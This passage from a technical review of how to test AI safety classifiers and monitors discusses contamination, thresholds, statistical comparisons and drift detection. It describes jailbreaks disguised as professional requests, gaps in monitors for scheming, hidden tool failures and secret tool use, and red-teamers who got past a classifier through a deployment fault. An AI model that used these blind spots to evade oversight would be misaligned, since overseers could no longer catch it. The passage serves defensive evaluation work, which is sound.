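| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B may not have become worse at catching dangerous prompts, since it caught about a fifth of them in both the public set and the new one. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, supposedly the best generalizer, also hardly changed, but it misclassified a third of the safe prompts. Those errors barely lower its score on a test where 93% of the prompts are harmful. In Young's error analysis, this model allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so for more than a third of them it presumably gave no verdict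 that the scoring program could read. It sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Qwen3Guard's recall really did fall, though, from about 90% to about a third, which took it from ahead of Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B to behind it. Both models misclassified few of the safe prompts. This is the study's best evidence of a ranking inversion. However, almost all of those safe prompts came from the public set, and the ten new ones are too few to show whether either model would wrongly block new safe prompts more often.

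### Contamination, difficulty or a different policy

Young suggests that one cause of the fall was contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the models' training data, but concedes that the results can't prove this. Differences within the public data count against a simple version of the idea, in which being public is enough to make a prompt easy. Averaged over all ten models, the error rate was 57% on one public collection of jailbreaks and 55% on another, but between 9% and 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, although developers could have trained on any of these.

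Difficulty is at least as good an explanation. The JailbreakBench examples in the paper ask openly for something harmful, such as a phishing email. Many of the new prompts hide the harmful purpose behind a professional reason. One claims to come from a penetration-testing team and asks how to bypass multi-factor authentication. The phishing request would probably be easier to classify, even for a guard model trained on neither set. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias toward attack styles expected to succeed. Such a bias would lower the scores of guard models in general rather than single out Qwen3Guard.

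Some of the labels are also doubtful. The study's attack categories include a customer's request for a late refund after a grandmother's death, a question about how an organization would detect a disinformation campaign, and the question "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" The published error rates count any allowed prompt in that last question's category as a missed attack, but most people would want a guard model to allow the question, since the answer prevents accidents. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), which shows that they applied the same standard, but not that Alibaba's policy uses it.

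The prompts being compared differ in age, difficulty and probably the policy behind their labels. To separate the effects of age and difficulty, a tester could write new prompts as blunt as JailbreakBench's and disguise JailbreakBench's own requests as professional questions. If contamination caused the fall in score, Qwen3Guard should do worse on the new blunt prompts than on the old ones. If difficulty caused it, the disguise should lower the score for both old and new requests. Someone who has read the guard model's policy would need to check the doubtful labels separately.

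### An injection detector on a test of harmful requests

In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their small detector of injections and jailbreaks with protectai-v2, an injection detector with 184 million parameters. On 50 prompts the team had generated with a language model, protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000. On JBB-Behaviors, the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, its F1 was 0.000. They present this drop as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorized public data and couldn't generalize to attacks published after its release.

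JBB-Behaviors mostly tests whether a classifier recognizes harmful requests, not whether it detects injections. Its harmful requests are direct, such as a request for a phishing email. They contain no planted instruction and don't tell a model to ignore its rules, so there is no injection to detect. protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which is roughly what a good injection detector should do. This result isn't evidence about how protectai-v2 handles new injections, but it does mean the operator needs a different filter for harmful requests.

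The memorization claim has little support either. Neves and colleagues disclose partial leakage in the 50 prompts, because the model that generated them may have reproduced well-known attacks, but they don't report finding any of the prompts in protectai-v2's training data. With only 50 cases, a perfect score is also compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

The zero is also inconsistent with the paper's description of the JBB-Behaviors figures as the highest F1 over all thresholds. When half the requests in a test are harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.667, so no classifier with an adjustable threshold can have a maximum of zero. The zero must come from one fixed threshold. GuardNet's maximum, 0.714, is barely above 0.667, and GuardNet flags 53% of the harmless requests at that threshold.

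GuardNet didn't meet the condition about freezing. Its F1 on the 50 prompts was 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, so that result depends heavily on the threshold. Its F1 of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors required a third threshold, 0.80, which the team found by trying thresholds on that benchmark. The paper calls the evaluation blind but also warns readers not to tune a threshold on the final test. AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and GuardNet's fell from 0.947 on the 50 prompts to 0.747 on JBB-Behaviors. This drop is better evidence of a loss than the F1 scores, because GuardNet's developers had included harmful content in its training and so meant it to do at least part of this task.

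### Restricting the training data

Companies rarely publish everything their models trained on, so outsiders can't check whether a commercial classifier's training data overlaps with a test set. A tester can instead limit the test to cases written after the model's release. The model can't have trained on those cases, but it may have trained on older attacks that are nearly the same.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, get around this by training their own classifiers on data they control. Their benchmark is called MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. It works as follows:

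1. The researchers took prompts from a public dataset and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the harm and sorted the answers. This gave 85,164 conversations with a safe or unsafe label.
2. They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and built a test set for each.
3. They checked for leakage by having a language model look for each of the seven kinds in samples of the training data. It usually found them in under 1% of the conversations, and most of those turned out to be the checking model's mistakes.
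4. They trained guard models on the restricted set and set the threshold so that 1% of safe conversations from the training source would raise an alarm.
5. They measured recall on the seven sets, and counted false alarms on 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

The leakage check looks for repeated types of failure, so it would catch an old idea in new words that a search for matching text would miss.

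The researchers also tested whether detectors of unfamiliar input would help. One of these uses the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the guard model's activations for the safe training conversations and computes their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. A new conversation with activations x gets the score

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

One detector measures how far a conversation is from the average safe conversation, giving more weight to differences in directions where safe conversations rarely vary. A second detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the new one. Feng and colleagues multiply the detector's score by a weight and add it to the guard model's score. They chose the weight using only conversations from the training source, so none of the seven excluded kinds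 influenced it.

The table gives recall for guard models based on Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, from the training source | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Hiding that a tool failed or doesn't exist | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using tools in secret | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
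| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven excluded kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's main result is that average recall rises from 39% to 45%, but those averages include the in-distribution set in the first row. Over the seven excluded kinds alone, recall is 31% for the guard model and 38% or 39% with the detectors. The gain is therefore slightly larger, but recall is lower both with and without the detectors.

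A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors did better on the seven kinds than a model about 20 times as large without them, averaging 29.9% compared with 28.5%.

The detectors also raise many false alarms on unfamiliar input. The guard model alone flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, but with the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data, it flagged 7.6%, and recall on the excluded kinds stayed about the same. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms. That seems right for languages they anticipate. But once the detector has Swahili data, Swahili is no longer unfamiliar, so we can't use the 7.6% to predict the false alarm rate for the next new language.

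The Swahili set only partly meets the condition about safe cases, because it changes the language while the dangerous sets change the type of failure. The guard model's zero false alarms could mean that it can recognize safe conversations in Swahili, or that it flags nothing in Swahili, and MOOD has no dangerous Swahili conversations to distinguish the two. Conversations in which the assistant honestly reports a failed tool call would be a better control for the two tool sets. A classifier that flagged every failed tool call would score very well on the first of those sets, and the Swahili test wouldn't reveal the problem.

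It's also debatable whether the task stays the same. The guard model learned to recognize harmful intent in ordinary answers, and nothing in its training marked a database query with a security hole as unsafe. On a strict reading, its 0% on insecure code resembles protectai-v2's zero on harmful requests. But Feng and colleagues want a monitor for failures that nobody foresaw, so its task includes any kind of misbehaviour. An operator who wants such a monitor should count the 0% as a failure, while one who only wants to filter harmful answers can ignore it.

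The base models' pretraining data is uncontrolled and probably includes descriptions of jailbreaks. This is less of a concern because such exposure would more likely raise recall than lower it, and recall was still low.

Adding some of the excluded kinds back into the training data showed how much the test sets resemble one another. Training on secret tool use raised recall on hidden tool failures from 0.6% to 28.4%. Adding six kinds and leaving out only scheming raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%. Part of that gain also comes from resemblance, since six guard models that each trained on one extra kind caught 58.4% of the scheming between them. The rest seems to come from training on the different kinds together. Extreme flattery showed no such extra gain, as the single model caught 58.2% of it and the six models caught 58.8% between them.

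MOOD lets outsiders be reasonably certain what data the classifier was trained on for safety, which they can't be with a commercial model. However, nobody deploys the classifiers it tests. Commercial guard models train on far more kinds of failure and may do better on MOOD's seven. MOOD can show that a method of building monitors fails on kinds of danger missing from the training data, but not how often a particular product does.

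### Definitions in law and medical regulation

European law requires independent testing but does not define independence. The EU AI Act defines testing data as data "used for providing an independent evaluation of the AI system" before the system goes on the market (European Commission, *Article 3*). Validation data is used to evaluate a trained system and to tune its settings and learning process, and it may be part of the training set. Cases that a team uses to choose a threshold are therefore validation data, even if the team calls them a test. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 left these definitions unchanged.

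The EU AI Act's definition of testing data doesn't require a different source, so a random split that was never used during development could arguably qualify. The Act's definitions also fit hand-written rules badly. Training data is data for fitting "learnable parameters", and a list of regular expressions has none. The cases that a rule author reads while writing are closest to validation data, though a plain rule set may not count as an AI system under the Act. Article 10 adds quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, but only for high-risk systems, and many safety classifiers may not be high-risk.

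The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), written with the Canadian and British regulators, says that developers should consider and address every source of dependence between training and test data, including patients, sites and the way the data was acquired. For an email classifier, the equivalents would be senders, companies and collection methods. A random split of one company's mail would leave the training and test sets sharing all three.

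The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices comes closest to requiring a distribution shift. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from "multiple sites different from those" that supplied that data. Several sites have an advantage over a single outside corpus because the spread in their scores gives some idea of how much the score may vary at a new site.

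Neither document specifies how different the new sites must be. The international version of the principles, IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), adds only that the extent of external validation should be proportionate to risk. By that standard, a classifier that can stop an agent from deleting a company's database would need more external validation than one that filters rude messages.

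## Planning, reporting and renewing an independent test

An independent test takes six steps:

1. Write down the safety policy and the traffic the classifier will face.
2. Commission several corpora from separate sources.
3. Freeze the rules, weights, prompts and thresholds.
4. Run every classifier once on every corpus.
5. Report each corpus separately, beside the in-distribution score.
6. Once anyone has used a corpus for repairs, treat it as development data and replace it.

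The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a similar order. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. They then list the safeguards, gather evidence with the help of third parties, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough.

Writing the policy first keeps the team from settling borderline cases in the classifier's favor. The description of the traffic should cover languages, typical lengths, the tools an agent can use and the rough share of dangerous cases. The team needs that share to calculate precision, and the people collecting the cases need the other details. Their brief should include nothing about how the classifier works.

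### Why several small corpora

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy varies from source to source with a standard deviation of τ, and the team tests n cases spread evenly over k sources. If p is the average accuracy over all sources, the standard error of the test's estimate of p is about

√( τ²/k + p(1 − p)/n )

With p at 85%, τ at 8 points and 900 cases in total, this gives:

| Plan | Standard error |
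|---|---|
| One source with 900 cases | 8.1 points |
| Three sources with 300 cases each | 4.8 points |
| Nine sources with 100 cases each | 2.9 points |

The usual confidence interval for the single large corpus would extend about 2 points either way because it leaves out τ. The real margin is about 16 points, but a team with only one source can't find that out. Even with nine sources, accuracy on a new source would typically differ from the average by about 8 points.

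In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the company mozilla.ai tested ten prompt-injection detectors on attacks planted in emails and in tables. One detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of the email attacks but only 2% of the table attacks. Pooling the attacks would have given a recall of 29%, a poor estimate of its recall on either type of attack.

PIGuard caught 96% and 94% of the attacks, and mozilla.ai recommends it on that basis. But PIGuard had trained on similar attacks from the same benchmark, BIPIA, so the test was not out-of-distribution for it. The published precision figures also imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Those prompts came from a different dataset, WildGuardMix, so this test doesn't show how often PIGuard would flag ordinary email.

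### Frozen thresholds and repeated runs

A threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases in the development data may flag 0.3% or 5% elsewhere. The team should keep the threshold fixed during the test and report the false-positive rate it gives on each corpus. Resetting it to get exactly 1% on each corpus would require labels, which an operator doesn't have for new traffic, so the test would measure a classifier that no operator could have had.

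*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates on both public data and production traffic for several of Anthropic's systems. The researchers set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were lower than planned, but they differed by a factor of almost two even though the systems had refused the same share of WildChat.

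One run is enough for rules, which always give the same verdict on the same input, but a language-model judge's verdicts may vary between runs. When mozilla.ai ran the judge FlowJudge three times on the same function calls, its F1 was 0.5 each time, but many individual verdicts changed, and agreement between runs (kappa) was only 0.26 or 0.27. For such a judge, the team should decide beforehand how many runs to make and how to combine them, and then report how much the runs disagreed.

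### Comparing two classifiers on the same cases

When two classifiers run on the same cases, the cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help to rank them. McNemar's test uses only the rest. Say classifier A is right on 85% of 200 cases and classifier B on 90%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 160 | 10 |
| A wrong | 20 | 10 |

If the two were equally accurate, each of the 30 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is the difference between the two kinds of disagreement divided by the square root of their sum:

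z = (20 − 10) / √(20 + 10) = 1.83

This is below 1.96, the usual cutoff for a 5% significance level, so 200 cases are too few to establish a lead of 5 points.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. In 29% of the scenarios, the version above wrongly found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, with a highest rate of 5.4%. The exact version's error rate never exceeded 5%, but the test was so strict that it would often miss real differences. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its error rate also never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, says researchers often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples.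 For the 20–10 split, the exact p-value is 0.099 and the mid-p value is 0.071.

To plan the size of a test, the team has to guess how often the classifiers will disagree. If d is the share of cases where exactly one is right and δ is the difference in accuracy, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

n = ( 1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²) )² / δ²

Medical researchers use this formula to plan comparisons of screening tools, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. If the classifiers disagree on 15% of cases (d = 0.15) and the difference to detect is 5 percentage points (δ = 0.05), the bracketed term is 0.759 + 0.323 = 1.082. Its square is 1.170, and dividing that by 0.0025 gives about 469. Distinguishing 85% from 90% therefore takes roughly 470 cases.

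| Cases where exactly one is right | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 6% | 186 |
| 15% | 469 |
| 22% | 688 |

Two similar judges might disagree on 6% of examples. A rule set and a judge would disagree on 22% if they made their errors independently, so comparing different kinds of classifiers takes a larger test.

It's better to run the comparison twice, once on the dangerous cases to count misses and once on the safe cases to count false alarms. In a single combined comparison, fewer false alarms can offset more missed attacks. All 470 cases then have to be dangerous ones if the team wants to tell 85% recall from 90%.

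If none of several small corpora has the required 470 cases, the team can pool their disagreements for McNemar's test, but the result applies only to those sources in those proportions. The evidence that the lead would hold on another source depends on how many sources agree. If two classifiers were equally likely to lead on any source, the chance that the same one would lead on all six sources is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

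### Reporting the results and replacing the corpus

Yang reported the AgentTrust results separately for the three corpora in June, so readers could see the rules' score fall from about 95% to 48%. Over all 1,119 cases pooled, the rules would have scored about 87%, ranking third of six classifiers, and Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored about 90%. An operator with unfamiliar traffic could not have seen the drop from the pooled score.

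For each corpus, a useful report gives who made it and when, the numbers of safe and dangerous cases, and the miss and false-positive rates with their margins of error, next to the in-distribution figures. It should also record what anyone on the team had seen of the corpus before the run.

After a bad result, the team should read the misses, although doing so turns the corpus into development data. Yang wrote the extra rule pack using separate cases, so the rise from 48% to 56% on the third corpus fairly measures how much the pack helped there.

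Once the team reads the cases the classifier missed, that corpus can no longer serve as an independent test, so the team should commission more corpora than the first test needs and leave some unread. A team with six sources might test on three now and three after repairing the classifier. Until someone reads the cases, the Ladder or a reusable holdout can let the team test on the same corpus more times by limiting how much each result reveals about it.

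### How Anthropic separates its test data from its training data

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard a chat model against requests for help with weapons. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples from it, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The two papers about them use different methods to keep the test attacks separate from the training data.

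In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) separated the training and test data by technique. They built 5,681 test attacks using methods of disguising a request that were not used to vary the training examples. The guarded model refused over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The test data did differ from the training data, but only narrowly, because the same team made both sets and all the attacks pursued the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The result is therefore much better evidence about new disguises than about new topics. The team also chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, so the 95% is a little too high unless the held-out attacks played no part in that choice.

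Cunningham and colleagues split the data by attacker. Their test set has about 7,000 exchanges, all from hired attackers whose work never entered the training data. This prevents one attacker's habits from appearing in both the training and test data, as a random split would allow. However, when the team combined two classifiers, it chose their relative weights using results on this same test set, so the test set was no longer untouched. This probably inflated the main combination's results only slightly, because equal weights were close to the best.

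Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from real traffic and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it processed live traffic but its verdicts had no effect on users, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests.

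A fixed corpus cannot measure how well a classifier handles an attacker who adapts to it. Sharma and colleagues also warn that attacks collected against one of their systems may not represent attacks aimed at its successor.

### What in-distribution tests are still good for

Developers should run a test on familiar cases after every change because it is fast and costs little to run, although it poorly predicts accuracy on other kinds of cases. Its main use is to catch regressions, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For this purpose, the individual verdicts matter more than the score. If a change fixes 12 cases and breaks 9, accuracy rises slightly, but the classifier may now miss a way to delete a customer's database.

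The same cases confirm that the classifier still catches known threats. An operator would be right to reject a classifier that misses "rm -rf /", however well it scores on an independent corpus.

Familiar cases also expose bugs in the code around a classifier. Leong tested three reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, as safety monitors. With a limit of 16 output tokens, none of them returned a valid score on any of 100 prompts, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that replaces a missing score with a default would hide this failure. OpenAI's o3 returned valid scores for half of the simple harmless prompts at a limit of about 46 tokens, but needed about 117 to do the same for the harmful test prompts. A quick check using only harmless prompts could therefore pass while the monitor failed on many attacks.

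Such bugs can also occur after the classifier has classified an answer. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their classifiers, and a deployment fault let these attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test that checked only the classifier's outputs would have missed this fault.

### Finding what a test suite leaves out

Developers can look for gaps in their existing cases before they pay for new ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, present a program called SafeAudit that does this for benchmarks of AI agents:

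1. A language model reads each benchmark case and writes a rule that would have stopped the agent's unsafe behaviour.
2. An algorithm and then a human reviewer cut these down to a short list that still makes every benchmark case safe.
3. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that users might set off, works out how each could go wrong, and turns them into new cases.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules in its instructions. The share that still ends in unsafe behaviour is the uncovered rate.

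In one new case, the agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious thread. No rule from the benchmark prevented this.

In five environments from one benchmark, the uncovered rate ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for an agent based on GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for one based on Qwen3-32B. The rate therefore depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. A weak model may ignore a rule that covers the case, and SafeAudit counts that as a gap in the benchmark. The language model that labelled the outcomes was also wrong about 8.5% of the time in validation, so labelling errors could account for much of the GPT-5 rate. The new cases are best treated as individual suggestions for what to test.

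Chen, Yan and colleagues tested agents, but developers could probably adapt the idea to a safety classifier by putting the rules from their test suite into a judge's prompt and looking for dangerous cases that the judge still allows. These cases are development data, and they can also help the team decide which outside sources to approach.

### Cost, realism and secrecy

Independent corpora are expensive because each one needs people to collect cases, others to label them, and someone to search for overlap with the development data. The number of cases needed depends on the question. Ranking two good classifiers may take hundreds, while finding out whether a classifier does far worse on new data takes far fewer. With 50 cases, a score of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 95%. A developer with little money could start with four corpora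 of 50 cases and pay for more only if the results are close.

The developer's own logs are often better than anything an outsider writes for measuring false alarms, because they resemble deployment more closely, and few sources are better than a shadow deployment like Anthropic's. Logs are much less useful for measuring misses, because nobody has labelled the traffic that the classifier let through. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a team would have to label about 300,000 random requests to find 300 dangerous ones. Logs also contain only attacks that people have already tried on that product. It makes sense to measure false alarms with recent logs and misses with independent corpora, as long as the independent corpora also supply some of the harmless cases.

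Published corpora lose value because developers may train later classifiers on them. But if a corpus is kept secret, outsiders can't check its labels. Readers could question some of the labels in Young's test of guard models only because the paper printed examples. A reasonable compromise is to publish each corpus when its replacement comes into use. Until then, a third party can hold the cases and run the classifiers, so that the developers receive only the scores.

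### Watching for drift after deployment

Traffic changes after the test, and labels for new traffic usually arrive late or never. Monitors therefore look for changes in something the operator can see without labels, such as the classifier's scores. In the study from June 2026, Leong compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

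F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 75% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.20. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set using unchanged traffic.

Leong counted 86.8% of 800 simulated streams as successes, meaning that the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every stream that changed, so the failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

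These were abrupt changes to mostly harmful traffic, which are easier to detect. In a simulation with a smaller change, the monitor reached 80% detection only when about 20% of the traffic was new. It would not detect a rare attack. But when Leong mixed ordinary, harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

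An alarm also doesn't mean the classifier has become less accurate. For one of the five kinds of shift, Leong's software cut off each text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still raised alarms, because the filler alone had changed the scores.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026), Sandoval and Topcu try to monitor errors more directly. They train two linear probes on the classifier's activations, one for cases it labeled safe and one for cases it labeled unsafe. Each probe estimates the chance that the verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong and raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common than in a reference period.

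They tested the alarm on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. In each run, the share of traffic from one new category rose slowly from zero towards 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. On their schedule, about 420 items from the new category had arrived by then. There were also 14 false alarms in 90 runs on unchanged traffic. As an alarm, this method has no clear advantage over a simpler monitor of the classifier's scores, similar to Leong's, which detected all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms in 90 runs.

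Its other purpose is repair. After an alarm, the operator labels a few hundred recent items, refits the probes, and accepts the new version if it performs about as well as the system did before the change. This succeeded in 79 of 100 episodes, with a median of 600 labels. But the new probes caught more of the dangerous items than the old ones in only 44 of those 79, so in many episodes there was little to repair. The acceptance test was also noisy, because it allowed recall to fall by up to 5 points when the standard error of the recall estimate was 3 to 7 points.

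Sandoval and Topcu simulated all of the drift. Their method also requires access to the classifier's activations, which commercial services rarely provide. The most worrying failures came when they introduced several new categories in sequence. After each repair, the monitor counted the latest category as normal traffic, and in two of the five sequences a later category then raised no alarm. Nobody labelled data without an alarm, so the operator would not have known whether the classifier was missing those attacks. The absence of alarms is therefore no reason to postpone the next independent test.
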